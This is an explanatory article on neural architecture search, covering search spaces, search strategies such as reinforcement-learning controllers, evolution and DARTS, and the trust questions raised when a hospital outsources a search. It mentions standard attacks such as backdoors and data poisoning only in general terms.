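# Neural architecture search and who can be trusted to run it

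## What is neural architecture search, and who is involved in it?

Neural architecture search (NAS) is the automatic design of a neural network's structure. A program proposes structures, estimates how well each would perform a given task, and keeps the best. Engineers used to do this by hand, through what Shukla, Sinha and Hamid (2026) describe in *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* as intuition, manual experiments and trial and error. Attempts to automate the job go back at least to the late 1980s. According to a survey by White, Safari and colleagues (2023), *Neural Architecture Search*, the field stayed small until Barret Zoph and Quoc Le published a widely read search method in 2017. By the time of the survey, more than a thousand papers had come out in two years. Most of the early work was on classifying images. Later researchers applied the methods to speech recognition,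 protein folding and weather prediction.

Organisations that pay someone else to run a search get back a network that nobody on their staff designed, and they have to decide how far to trust whoever ran the search.

### Networks, weights and architectures

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many small units, connected so that the output of one becomes an input to others. The units are called neurons, after the brain cells that loosely inspired them. Each connection has a numerical strength, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls a weight.

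The smallest useful example is one neuron with one input. In *AI-ANNE* (2025), a paper on running neural networks on microcontrollers, such a neuron multiplies its input $x$ by a weight $w$ and adds a second learned number, the bias $b$, which gives $z = wx + b$. With $w = 0.5$ and $b = -1$, an input of 4 gives $z = 1$ and an input of 1 gives $z = -0.5$. A fixed rule, the activation function, then turns $z$ into the neuron's output. One common rule keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so the outputs here would be 1 and 0. The formula for $z$ also appears in ordinary linear regression, which *Neural Networks as Linear Regression* (2026) treats as a network with a single hidden node, where the slopes are the weights and the intercept is the bias.

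Training finds the network's weights. A program feeds the network an example with a known answer, measures the error with a formula called the loss function, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times.

A network's architecture is the set of operations it contains and the connections between them, which stay fixed while training adjusts the network's learned numbers, called weights. In a network for images, an operation might be a 3x3 convolution, which slides a small filter across the picture. It might also be a pooling step, which shrinks the picture by summarising neighbouring values, or a skip connection, which passes its input along unchanged. The same architecture can have different weights depending on how it is trained. Two hospitals could start from one architecture, train it on their own patients' images, and end up with models that give different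 results for the same image.

Choosing an architecture is hard partly because larger networks are not reliably better. Shukla and colleagues trained networks of increasing size on synthetic points from different classes and plotted the boundary each network learned between the classes. The largest network's boundary formed small islands around individual training points. It classified those points correctly, but this made it worse at classifying points it had not been trained on. This is called overfitting, and it is why anyone comparing architectures needs more than one set of data.

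### Training, validation and test data

A hypothetical hospital has 40,000 chest X-rays, each marked by its radiologists as pneumonia or no pneumonia. It wants an image classifier, a program that sorts new X-rays in the same way. Nobody on its staff designs neural networks, so it pays a cloud service to find an architecture. Healthcare is one of the security-sensitive fields, along with finance and cyber-security, that Pang, Xi and colleagues (2021) had in mind when they asked, in *On the Security Risks of AutoML*, whether NAS brings new weaknesses.

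The hospital divides its images into three sets:

- 30,000 training images, from which each network learns its weights.
- 5,000 validation images, which serve to compare the trained networks with one another and pick a winner.
- 5,000 test images, which play no part in training or picking and give a final estimate of how the winner will do on new patients.

The EU AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence, makes the same distinctions. In the European Commission's *Article 3*, the Act's definitions page, training data is for fitting a system's "learnable parameters", validation data is for evaluating the trained system and tuning what it does not learn, and testing data is for "an independent evaluation" before the system goes on the market or into service. A network clearly does not learn its architecture in training, so the architecture should be chosen using validation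 data.

The third set is necessary because the search picks the winner by its score on the validation images, which makes that score too high on average, even though the images are new to the network. Suppose the service tries 1,000 architectures and each, once trained, would be right on exactly 90% of all future X-rays. Their scores on the 5,000 validation images would still vary by chance, and if their errors were independent, the highest score would be about 91.3%. Real networks make many of the same mistakes, so the effect in practice would be smaller, but it grows as the search tries more architectures. Only images that had no influence on the choice can correct for it.

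### Where NAS sits within AutoML

AutoML, short for automated machine learning, is software that makes design choices people used to make. White and colleagues apply the term to the whole pipeline, from cleaning the data and selecting features to choosing the architecture and the training settings. Pang and colleagues gave Microsoft Azure AutoML, Google Cloud AutoML and IBM Watson AutoAI as commercial examples in 2021. NAS is the part of AutoML that chooses the architecture.

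Neural architecture search is most closely related to the tuning of training settings. Practitioners call anything they must set before training starts a hyperparameter, and Shukla and colleagues divide hyperparameters into three groups. Some, such as the number of layers, describe the architecture. Others control the training process, such as the learning rate, which sets how far each correction moves the weights. The rest limit overfitting, for instance by switching off random neurons during training (dropout).

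On that division, NAS is hyperparameter tuning for the first group, and Shukla and colleagues class it as a subfield. White and colleagues accept that description but point out that the techniques are often substantially different, and they give a good reason. The learning rate can take the same values whatever the batch size (the number of examples the program handles between corrections), so the options form something like a grid, with one axis per setting. An architecture is a graph, and adding a layer creates choices that did not exist in the smaller network, about which operation goes there and which earlier outputs feed into it. General-purpose tuning software can sometimes handle this, but White and colleagues judge that methods made for graphs of operations are often much more efficient.

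### The three parts of a search

Most accounts of NAS follow a division into three parts that Elsken, Metzen and Hutter used in their survey, *Neural Architecture Search* (2018).

The search space is the set of architectures that the search may choose from. According to White and colleagues, common search spaces contain anywhere from a few thousand architectures to more than $10^{20}$. The hospital's search space might be every network that the service can assemble from a fixed set of convolutions, pooling steps and skip connections.

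The search strategy is the procedure that decides which architecture to look at next. An architecture under consideration is a candidate.

Performance estimation is how the search scores a candidate. The obvious way is to train each candidate fully and test it on the validation images, but if one candidate takes 12 hours to train, 1,000 candidates take 500 days on a single machine. Much of the research on NAS is therefore about estimates that need less computation.

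The strategy picks a candidate from the search space, the estimation step scores it, and the strategy uses the score to pick again, until time or money runs out. This division does not fully fit one-shot methods, which train a single large network, called a supernet, that contains every candidate, so that candidates share weights. The search space remains separate in these methods, but White and colleagues warn that choosing and scoring candidates are too entangled to be separate steps.

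### The objective

What the search is looking for has a compact statement. With the symbols slightly changed, Pang and colleagues' version is

$$\min_{a \in \mathcal{A}} R(a), \quad \text{where} \quad R(a) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\ell(a(x), y)\big].$$

Here $a$ is an architecture from the search space $\mathcal{A}$, $x$ is an input such as an X-ray, $y$ is its correct label, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the data that the pairs $(x, y)$ come from. The loss $\ell$ is large when the network's output $a(x)$ is far from $y$, and $R(a)$ is the expected loss, where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all such pairs. The goal is to find the architecture in the search space with the lowest expected loss.

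Nobody can compute this directly. The average should cover future patients, whose X-rays do not exist yet, and an architecture gives no useful output until it has weights. White and colleagues therefore give a version that a program can work on:

$$\min_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}(w^*(a), a) \quad \text{where} \quad w^*(a) = \arg\min_{w} \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(w, a).$$

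It is easiest to read from the inside out. For each architecture $a$ in the search space $\mathcal{A}$, the search finds the weights $w^*(a)$ with the lowest loss on the training data. It then measures the loss of the architecture with those weights on the validation data, and chooses the architecture with the lowest validation loss. Suppose three candidates for the hospital have training losses of 0.30, 0.15 and 0.02, and validation losses of 0.32, 0.21 and 0.35. The search should return the second. The third has mostly memorised its 30,000 images.

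Mathematicians call this kind of problem bilevel because one optimisation sits inside another. Shukla and colleagues compare it to a manufacturer setting a wholesale price, knowing that a retailer will respond with whatever order is most profitable for the retailer. The manufacturer has to work out that response before judging a price, just as judging an architecture requires some idea of how well it would perform after training.

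White and colleagues' full definition also fixes a budget and a training procedure. "The best architecture" therefore means the best one that a particular search found in a given space, using a given training procedure and amount of computing time. A customer who sees only the winner has little information for judging any of these. White and colleagues mention variants that cap the network's size, but the basic objective considers only validation loss. Two candidates with equal losses count as equally good, even if one is easier to attack.

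Pang and colleagues trained seven well-known hand-designed architectures and ten from NAS methods under identical settings, which gives a sense of what the customer stands to gain. On CIFAR10, a standard collection of tiny colour photographs in ten classes, the best hand-designed network reached 96.8% accuracy and the best NAS network 97.2%. On a shrunken 60-class subset of ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, they reached 73.9% and 76.8%. These gains are real but modest, and 32-by-32-pixel pictures are very different from chest X-rays.

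### Who takes part

The hospital is the customer, the party that wants a model and relies on others for part of the search. It is also the data owner and contributes the labelled X-rays. A supplier contributes a search space, search code or a finished architecture. The supplier could be a company or a university group that publishes its software for free. The operator, in this case the cloud service, runs the search and reports the architecture it selected. The host keeps the trained model on its machines and returns an output for each image it receives. The end user is the radiologist, who submits a new patient's X-ray and decides what to do with the output.

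One company can fill several of these roles. The hospital's cloud service might write its own search code, run the search and host the result, or it might download the code from a supplier the hospital has never heard of. It matters who holds which role because each gives access to different things that could be misused.

The EU AI Act divides these roles differently. Its "operator" can be a provider, product manufacturer, deployer, authorised representative, importer or distributor, which is much broader than the party that runs a search. According to the European Commission's page, "provider" includes a body that has an AI system developed and puts it into service under its own name. Read literally, that could make the hospital the provider of a classifier whose architecture it did not help design.

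### The attacks that recur

Pang and colleagues tested networks found by architecture search against five kinds of attack that come up throughout the literature on NAS security. Most of these attacks have a standard definition in the glossary in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

- An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a finished model misclassifies it.
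- Data poisoning is the insertion or alteration of training examples so that the resulting model is worse or serves the attacker.
- A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input carries a trigger known to the attacker, such as a small white square in the corner of an X-ray.
- Membership inference is an attempt to find out whether a particular record, say one patient's X-ray, was among the training data.
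- Copying a model through its answers means sending it many inputs, recording the outputs, and training a replica to match them.

Pang and colleagues call the last of these functionality stealing. The replica behaves like the original but may have a quite different internal structure. Vassilev and colleagues use the term model extraction for attempts to obtain the architecture or weights themselves. Model extraction could cost a company more than functionality stealing if its product is the architecture it searched for.

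## What can a search choose from?

A search can return only an architecture that is in its search space, so whoever designs the space decides much of the result before the search starts. White and colleagues call the space perhaps the most essential ingredient of NAS. Every space fixes some features of the network and leaves the others open, and the main kinds of space differ in which features they fix.

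### Chains of layers

The simplest spaces arrange the layers in a chain, each feeding the next. Such a space usually starts from a good hand-designed network, keeps its overall plan, and leaves a few choices open within each layer. ProxylessNAS, for example, starts from MobileNetV2, a network designed for phones. The search picks the filter size in each block and how much the block widens the data internally. Chains are also common for transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. One space that White and colleagues describe keeps the GPT design and leaves open the number of layers, their width and the number of attention heads, which relate each word to other words.

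For *NATS-Bench*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained every network in two small search spaces and published the results, so that other researchers could test a search method by looking up scores. In one of the spaces, the connections and operations are fixed, and the search picks only the number of channels (the separate feature maps a layer produces) in each of five layers. Each layer has eight options, which gives $8^5 = 32{,}768$ networks.

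Chains are easy to build and often contain strong networks that a search finds quickly. They are unlikely to contain anything new.

### Repeated cells

The opposite approach is to let the search choose the connections across the whole network. Several groups did this in 2017 and 2018, but such spaces are very slow to search. *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (2019) explains that the graph of an entire network has too many nodes and connections, so researchers usually search for a smaller building block, called a cell, and repeat it. Human designers had already done this with ResNet, a widely used image network that repeats one pattern many times.

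A cell is a directed graph, a set of points joined by one-way arrows. In NATS-Bench's other space, the cell has four nodes, with an arrow from each node to every later one:

```
1 ──► 2 ──► 3 ──► 4
1 ────────► 3
1 ──────────────► 4
      2 ────────► 4
```

Node 1 is the cell's input and node 4 is its output. Each arrow applies an operation to the data that passes along it, and each node adds up whatever arrives. Four nodes give $4 \times 3 / 2 = 6$ connections. The search assigns one of five operations to each connection: a 1x1 convolution, a 3x3 convolution, 3x3 average pooling, a skip connection, or "zeroize", which removes the connection. The six choices are independent, so the space contains

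$$5^6 = 15{,}625 \text{ architectures.}$$

One of them is close to ResNet's pattern. It has 3x3 convolutions from node 1 to node 2 and from node 2 to node 3, skip connections from node 3 to node 4 and from node 1 to node 4, and nothing on the other two connections.

Many of the 15,625 cells are duplicates in practice. If nothing flows into node 2, for instance, the operations on the arrows leaving it make no difference. Dong and colleagues count about 6,500 unique architectures. They kept the cell small because they had to train every version. A fifth node would have meant ten connections and $5^{10}$ cells, or nearly 9.8 million.

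Everything outside the cell is fixed. Each network in this space begins with the same convolution, continues with three stacks of five identical cells, shrinks the image between stacks in the same way, and ends with the same classifier.

The best-known cell space comes from Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*. Their cell receives the outputs of the two previous cells and has four intermediate nodes, each of which keeps two incoming connections. The first intermediate node has only two possible sources and so one possible pair. The next three can choose among 3, 6 and 10 pairs. Each of the eight connections then takes one of seven operations, mostly convolutions and pooling steps. The number of possible cells is

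$$(1 \times 3 \times 6 \times 10) \times 7^8 \approx 1.04 \times 10^9.$$

The search designs two such cells, a normal one and one that halves the image's height and width, so there are about $10^{18}$ possible architectures. *About Agent Platform Vertex AI Neural Architecture Search*, Google Cloud's documentation for its commercial search service, gives a figure of up to $10^{20}$ architecture choices.

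| Search space | What the search picks | Architectures |
|---|---|---|
| NATS-Bench, cells | Operations on 6 connections | 15,625 |
| NATS-Bench, sizes | Channels in 5 layers | 32,768 |
| NAS-Bench-101 | Connections and operations in one cell | 423,624 |
| DARTS | Two cells | About $10^{18}$ |
| Google Cloud's service | Depends on the space the customer uses | Up to $10^{20}$ |
| NASNet | Two larger cells | $10^{35}$ |

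These counts are a poor guide to variety. All $10^{18}$ networks in the DARTS image space are stacks of similar cells, and White and colleagues report that the networks' accuracies differ rather little. Cells are practical, though, because a cell found on small pictures usually works on larger ones if the engineer stacks more copies and adds more filters.

### Hierarchies

A hierarchical space lets the search make design choices at more than one level. In a three-level version that White and colleagues describe, the bottom level is a set of basic operations. The search combines these into small patterns, then combines the patterns into larger ones. The person who designs the space still fixes the basic operations and usually the number of levels. In a simpler, two-level form, the search designs the blocks and also makes choices such as how many to use.

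Hierarchies can express more varied networks than a single repeated cell. They also describe a large network compactly, which can make searching more efficient, but they are harder to implement.

### Hardware limits

A search in any of these spaces can also limit the finished network's memory use or its latency, which is the time it needs to produce one output. The hospital might require an answer within half a second on an ordinary ward computer. The space still determines which layers and connections are available, and the limit rules out combinations that exceed it.

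Google Cloud's service runs candidates on a device the customer chooses and measures their latency and memory use. It combines those measurements with accuracy into a single reward, so a slow candidate can rank below a faster one that is slightly less accurate. The choice of device matters. MnasNet, an earlier product of this technique, reached 75.2% accuracy with a latency of 78 milliseconds on a Pixel phone. Google Cloud expects the same accuracy at 50 milliseconds if the search is rerun with latency measured on one of its own cloud processors.

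### Grammars

Ericsson, Espinosa and colleagues (2024), in *einspace*, defined a space by a grammar, a set of rules for replacing symbols with other symbols until only operations remain. The central rule is

$$M \to M\,M \;\mid\; B\,M\,A \;\mid\; P\,M\,R \;\mid\; C.$$

$M$ stands for a module, any piece of network with one input and one output. The rule can replace $M$ with two modules in a row; a branching step $B$, modules on the branches, and a step $A$ that merges the branches; a rearrangement $P$, a module, and a second rearrangement $R$; or a single computation $C$.

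The grammar can build a convolution from other operations, though it has no single operation for one. The program replaces $M$ with $P\,M\,R$. It turns $P$ into a step that cuts the image into patches, the inner $M$ into a linear layer that multiplies each patch by learned weights, and $R$ into a step that reassembles the image. To add a skip connection, it copies the input, sends one copy through the convolution, leaves the other unchanged, and adds the two. The same rules can produce the attention operation of a transformer.

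A module can contain further modules, so this space has no largest network. Ericsson and colleagues set the probability of the last option, $C$, at 0.32, because at 0.31 or below the replacements might never end. The grammar also tracks the data's shape, so it never adds two arrays of different sizes.

Even this space restricts which networks the search can consider. Every split must produce two, four or eight branches, the branches must merge again, and a standard final layer makes the prediction. The grammar also excludes recurrence, which means repeating the same computation at each step of a sequence, so the search cannot find a recurrent network however long it runs.

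### How much the space decides

Google Cloud suggests about 2,000 trials for a full search. In a space of $10^{20}$ candidates, that is one in every $5 \times 10^{16}$. The result of such a search depends heavily on how good the typical candidate is, and whoever designs the space largely controls that.

*On Network Design Spaces for Visual Recognition* (2019) measured this effect by running the same algorithm on five published spaces. The algorithm was random search, which draws candidates at random and keeps the best. After adjusting for network complexity, the paper found that the DARTS space did best and that the NASNet and Amoeba spaces were noticeably worse than the others. The PNAS space had dropped five operations that the earlier NASNet search never selected, so part of the gain that people credited to a better algorithm may have come from a better list of operations.

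Ericsson and colleagues give figures that allow a comparison in both directions. These are average accuracies over the same eight classification datasets:

| Search space | Random search | More elaborate search |
|---|---|---|
| DARTS | 80.4% | 80.3% (PC-DARTS) |
| Bonsai | 49.4% | 80.4% (Bonsai-Net) |
| einspace | 59.8% | 74.7% (evolution) |

Under random search, changing the space moves the average by 31 points. Changing the algorithm moves it by 0.1 points within the DARTS space, but in the other two spaces the better algorithm gains 15 and 31 points. Ericsson and colleagues copied the DARTS and Bonsai figures from an earlier paper, so differences in training may explain some of the gaps between spaces. Still, the common claim that the space matters more than the algorithm seems right for well-tuned spaces like DARTS and doubtful for broad ones. A fair summary of this table is that the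 space matters at least as much as the algorithm.

Studies of small cell spaces mostly find that even random search comes close to the best network available. On CIFAR10, the candidate with the highest validation accuracy in NATS-Bench's cell space reaches 94.37% on the test images, while evolutionary search averaged 94.02% and random search 93.86%. *Neural Predictor for Neural Architecture Search* (2019) reports that random search over 2,000 networks in NAS-Bench-101 averaged 93.66%, against 94.18% for the best available, and treats this gap as a large margin for improvement. The best network makes about 8% fewer errors, which might matter to a hospital, but the gap is small compared with the differences between spaces. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026), evolution and random search each won three tasks within one space, apparently because strong candidates were so common there.

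A search algorithm can still fail in a good search space. DARTS is also the name of a search method, and Dong and colleagues found that its simpler version averaged 59.8% accuracy on CIFAR10, while random search reached 93.9% in the same cell space. The DARTS search had settled on cells with too many skip connections.

### What a narrow space gives up

A narrow search space is quick to search, and nearly any network in it will run. On CIFARTile, a harder task based on CIFAR10, PC-DARTS reached 92.3% accuracy in its space of convolutions. Evolutionary search in einspace, a broader space, reached 58.3% from a random start and 62.8% when Ericsson and colleagues seeded it with good hand-designed networks.

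Whoever designs such a search space must already know which parts are worth including. Woehrle, Ericsson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Searching for Autoregressive Neural Architectures from Fundamental Operations* that this is why NAS did not discover attention before people did. A search among cells of convolutions can find a good convolutional network but never a transformer. On a language dataset in the einspace experiments, evolution seeded with a mix of known designs reached 97.9%, while the best of the three earlier NAS methods reached 90.1%. But a broad search can require an impractical amount of computation. AutoML-Zero, which starts from basic mathematical operations, needed several thousand processors for days to rediscover components as simple as a linear layer.

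Woehrle and colleagues extended einspace to models that predict the next item in a sequence, such as the next character in a text. The grammar's only way to mix information along the sequence was some variant of attention, so every architecture they found used one, often alongside convolutions. They then added two ready-made recurrent operations and searched again for each task separately. On a task of copying selected items, the best accuracy rose from 82.1% to 99.8%, although on a harder version it fell slightly, from 98.1% to 96.9%.

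Their work also shows that the designer of a broad space may not know everything it contains. Early versions of the new grammar had bugs that let networks with certain rare combinations of operations look ahead in the text. Because the whole text is present during training, these networks could copy the next character, and they scored very well. Woehrle and colleagues discovered the bugs because the evolutionary search kept finding those combinations. They later added a check that replaces the future text with padding and confirms that the prediction stays the same.

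A search space is a list of permitted parts, so whoever writes it limits both what a search can find and what an attacker can hide in the structure. If the hospital's list contains only the five NATS-Bench operations in a fixed skeleton, the architecture has no place for a component built to react to a white square in the corner of an X-ray. Someone could still train that reaction into the weights. A broad grammar leaves more room for such a component and is harder to read through. The protection depends on nobody tampering with the list, and on knowing who or what wrote it, since language models now write some search spaces. Google Cloud lets customers write their own space, but advises them to have an in-house team that knows which parts of an architecture to vary. The hospital has no such team, so it would probably have to accept a list that someone else wrote.

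## How does a search decide what to try next?

The simplest strategy is random search, which ignores earlier scores, so its choices don't improve as the search goes on. But it needs almost no tuning, and a thousand machines can run it at once because no candidate depends on another.

Other strategies use the scores so far to choose what to try next. Bayesian optimisation uses a statistical model to predict each untried candidate's score and estimate how uncertain that prediction is. Suppose the hospital's best network so far correctly classifies 93.0% of the validation X-rays. The model predicts 92.8% for one candidate, give or take 0.1 points, and 92.0% for another, give or take 3 points. The search should try the one with the lower prediction, because its greater uncertainty gives it a much better chance of beating 93.0%.

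Bayesian optimisation, reinforcement learning and evolution all treat a candidate architecture as a black box. Each evaluation produces a score but doesn't show which change to the architecture would have raised it. *Warm-starting DARTS using meta-learning* (2022) describes all three as inefficient for this reason.

### A controller trained by reward

The preprint *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (Zoph and Le, 2016) introduced the method that revived the field. The method represents an architecture as a list of choices and trains a small recurrent network, the controller, to produce such lists. For the first layer of an image classifier, the controller assigns a probability to each of four filter heights and samples one. That choice becomes an input to the next, the filter width, and so on through the number of filters and the later layers. To add skip connections,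 the controller also outputs a separate probability for each earlier layer that it feeds into the current one.

A program then builds the network, trains it for 50 passes through 45,000 CIFAR10 images, and measures its accuracy on 5,000 validation images. That accuracy is the controller's reward. Ordinary training depends on calculating how a slight change in each weight would change the error, but there is no slight change that leads from one filter size to another. Zoph and Le therefore used REINFORCE, a rule from 1992 that needs only the choices and the reward:

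$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) \approx \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta \log P(a_t \mid a_1,\dots,a_{t-1};\theta)\,(R_k - b).$$

Here $\theta$ is the controller's weights and $J(\theta)$ is its expected reward. The left-hand side is the gradient, the direction in which to change $\theta$ so that $J$ rises fastest. The controller samples $m$ architectures, each with $T$ choices. The choice at step $t$ is $a_t$, and the reward for architecture $k$ is $R_k$. The baseline $b$ is a running average of earlier accuracies. The logarithm term gives the direction that makes a choice more likely, and $R_k - b$ determines whether to move in that direction or the opposite one, and how far.

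Take a controller with a single choice to make, between a convolution and a pooling step. It holds one number for each, $\theta_1 = \theta_2 = 0$, and turns them into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$P_1 = \frac{e^{\theta_1}}{e^{\theta_1}+e^{\theta_2}} = 0.5.$$

It picks the convolution, and the trained network earns a reward of 0.9 against a baseline of 0.8. The derivative of $\log P_1$ is $1 - P_1 = 0.5$ with respect to $\theta_1$ and $-P_2 = -0.5$ with respect to $\theta_2$. With a step size of 1, $\theta_1$ rises by $0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.05$ and $\theta_2$ falls by the same amount, so

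$$P_1 = \frac{1}{1+e^{-0.1}} \approx 0.525.$$

If the network's reward had been 0.7, the probability of the convolution would have dropped to about 0.475. Without the baseline, the reward of 0.9 would have raised it to 0.711. But if the controller had picked pooling and received a reward of 0.8, the probability of pooling would have risen to 0.690, so the controller would move sharply towards whichever operation it happened to try. Subtracting the baseline keeps the gradient estimate correct on average and makes it much less noisy.

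On CIFAR10, Zoph and Le used the cube of the accuracy as the reward, which enlarges the differences between high accuracies. Improving accuracy from 0.90 to 0.95 raises the reward from 0.73 to 0.86.

The controller learns slowly because it receives only one reward for each whole network. If an otherwise good network includes a poor pooling step, the controller becomes more likely to choose that step again, along with the rest of the network. Only a large number of samples can separate the poor step from the good ones. On CIFAR10, the controller tried 12,800 architectures, with 800 in training at any time, each on its own graphics processor (GPU), the chip most researchers use to train networks. It started with six-layer networks and added two layers after every 1,600 candidates.

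The best architecture had a test error of 4.47%. Zoph and Le then widened every layer by hand, which reduced the error to 3.65%. A similar hand-designed network had reached 3.74%, and the best hand-designed network in their comparison had reached 3.46%. The controller's designs were as good as human ones on this dataset, but not clearly better.

In their follow-up, *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition*, Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues (2017) kept the controller but had it design cells. Each cell has five blocks and each block takes five choices, so a pair of cells takes 50 choices. This search produced NASNet. The researchers searched on CIFAR10, stacked more copies of the winning cells, and trained the result on ImageNet, where it reached 82.7% accuracy, 1.2 points above the best published hand-designed network.

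### Evolution that discards the oldest

Evolutionary search keeps a population of trained networks and makes new ones by altering the good ones. The best-known version comes from Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018), in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*. They filled a population with 100 random architectures from the NASNet space, trained them all, and then repeated these steps:

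1. Draw 25 networks from the population at random.
2. Copy the architecture of the most accurate one.
3. Change the copy in one place, by moving one connection to a different source or replacing one operation. In 5% of cycles, leave it as it is.
4. Train the copy, measure its validation accuracy, and add it to the population.
5. Discard the oldest network in the population.

The changes are random, so the search improves only because it copies accurate networks more often. The sample size controls how strongly the search favours them. When draws allow repeats, the best network in the population has about a 22% chance of appearing in a sample of 25. With a sample of one, the choice of parent would also be random.

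The last step, removing the oldest network, is the unusual one. Earlier methods of this type discarded the worst network in the sample. But training is noisy, so a mediocre architecture sometimes scores well by luck. If only poor scores lead to removal, the lucky network can stay for the whole search and fill the population with its descendants. The age rule removes it after 100 cycles. Its architecture can survive longer only through an unchanged copy, which has to train from scratch and score well again. Real and colleagues offered this explanation as a conjecture and tested it in an artificial search space where noise was the only difficulty. The age rule did better there too.

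Real and colleagues also ran evolution, a reinforcement-learning controller and random search five times each, with the same search space, training code and limit of 20,000 networks. Evolution led early on and took roughly half as long as the controller to reach half of its maximum accuracy. By the end, the two were about equally accurate, and both beat random search. The evolved networks also needed fewer calculations per image. This may be because small networks finish training sooner and so get copied sooner, though the team did not verify this.

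This is good evidence that evolution can match a controller with a much simpler method, though the main comparison covers one search space and one dataset. Smaller experiments across three spaces and three datasets supported the same conclusion.

### One network that contains all the candidates

Both methods train thousands of networks, measure each one's accuracy, and throw the weights away. In *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing*, Pham, Guan and colleagues (2018) identified this as the main computational bottleneck. Their method, ENAS, avoids it by training a supernet, whose weights all the candidates share.

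The four-node NATS-Bench cell has six connections, each with five possible operations. Two of these operations, the 1x1 and 3x3 convolutions, have filters to train, so a supernet needs only $6 \times 2 = 12$ sets of filters per cell to cover all 15,625 candidates. The 3x3 convolution between nodes 1 and 2 appears in $5^5 = 3{,}125$ of those candidates, and all of them use the same filters for it.

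ENAS still has a controller that learns by REINFORCE. Training alternates between the supernet and the controller:

- With the controller fixed, the program goes through the training images in batches of 128. For each batch the controller samples one architecture, and the program updates only the weights that this architecture uses.
- With the weights fixed, the controller samples architectures for about 2,000 steps. Each gets its reward immediately, from its accuracy on a batch of validation images with the shared weights, and the program updates the controller.

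On CIFAR10, the search made 310 passes through the training images. The controller then sampled several architectures, the program scored each on a single batch, and Pham and colleagues trained only the highest-scoring one from scratch.

When candidates share weights, nothing guarantees that this alternation will settle on a solution, as *Understanding Neural Architecture Search Techniques* (2019) points out. Each candidate also keeps changing the weights the others use, so none gets the weights that would suit it best, and scores based on shared weights may not rank candidates as full training would.

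### Choices as mixtures

DARTS, the method of Liu and colleagues, also trains a supernet but has no controller. Instead of picking one operation for a connection, it runs all of them and adds up their outputs in adjustable proportions. Every connection has its own set of numbers, one number $\alpha_o$ for each operation $o$, and the proportion for that operation is

$$p_o = \frac{e^{\alpha_o}}{\sum_k e^{\alpha_k}}.$$

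For an input $x$, the connection passes on the weighted sum $\sum_o p_o\, o(x)$. The weights $p_o$ come from the same softmax function that the controller used, so they are positive and add up to one.

Suppose a connection has three possible operations, and $\alpha$ is 1.1 for a convolution, 0.7 for a skip connection and 0 for average pooling. The exponentials are about 3.00, 2.01 and 1, which gives proportions of 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17. If the three operations output 4, 3 and 2 at some point in the image, the connection passes on

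$$0.50 \times 4 + 0.33 \times 3 + 0.17 \times 2 = 3.33.$$

A slight change in any $\alpha$ now causes a slight change in the loss, so the program can calculate which way to move every $\alpha$ at once. A controller would have to try different architectures to get this information.

The search then solves the nested problem from the first section, with the numbers $\alpha$ in place of a single architecture: $\alpha$ should minimise the validation loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}$, and the weights $w$ the training loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}$. Finding the best weights exactly would mean training the whole supernet again after each change to $\alpha$. DARTS takes one trial step of training instead, and alternates between two updates:

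1. Move $\alpha$ to reduce $\mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}\big(w - \xi \nabla_w \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(w,\alpha),\, \alpha\big)$, where $\xi$ is the size of the trial step.
2. Move $w$ to reduce $\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(w, \alpha)$.

A version that needs less computation sets $\xi = 0$, which assumes that the weights do not change when $\alpha$ changes. Liu and colleagues show how this can fail on a toy problem with one weight and one architecture number, where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}} = (w-\alpha)^2$ and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{val}} = \alpha w - 2\alpha + 1$. Training pulls $w$ towards $\alpha$. Substituting $w = \alpha$ turns the validation loss into $(\alpha - 1)^2$, so the right answer is $\alpha = 1$, with a loss of zero. With $\xi = 0$, the search treats $w$ as fixed, so the slope is $w - 2$, which is zero only when $w = 2$. The search settles at $\alpha = w = 2$, where the loss is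 1. With $\xi = 0.5$, the trial step takes $w$ exactly to $\alpha$, and the search finds the right answer. On CIFAR10, the version with a trial step produced a network with 2.76% test error, compared with 3.00% for the version with $\xi = 0$.

Keeping the two datasets separate also matters. When Liu and colleagues adjusted $\alpha$ and $w$ together on all of the data, the error was 3.56% with one procedure and 4.16% with another, both worse than the 3.29% from their random-search baseline. They suspect that $\alpha$ had overfitted the data used to train the weights.

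At the end, the program turns the mixtures back into an ordinary architecture. For each node of an image cell, it keeps the two strongest incoming operations from different earlier nodes and drops the rest. In the example above, it would keep the convolution. Liu and colleagues then discarded the supernet's weights, built a larger network from the chosen cells, and trained it from scratch.

### Why DARTS drifts towards skip connections

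DARTS trains a network that mixes candidate operations but returns one that doesn't. If the search runs for too long, the returned cells often consist mainly of skip connections, as they did in the NATS-Bench cell space. *Differentiable Architecture Search with Random Features* (2022) cites an earlier finding that after a very long search, such as 200 passes through the data, every connection in the normal cell becomes a skip connection.

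In *Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search* (2019), Zela, Elsken and colleagues showed that shrinking the space does not prevent this. Three of their four main test spaces were simplified versions of the original DARTS space, which should have made good cells easier to find, but skip connections dominated the cells found in all three. In the fourth, the search could choose only between a convolution and an operation that replaces its input with random noise, and in the CIFAR10 normal cell it chose noise for five of eight operations.

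Zela and colleagues also built a space of only 81 architectures and trained every one, so they knew which was best. DARTS got close to the best one, but after about 40 passes it began to select worse cells. The supernet's validation error did not reveal this decline, so an operator who watched only that number would have reported a successful search. Zela and colleagues found the problem only when they trained the selected cells from scratch and tested them.

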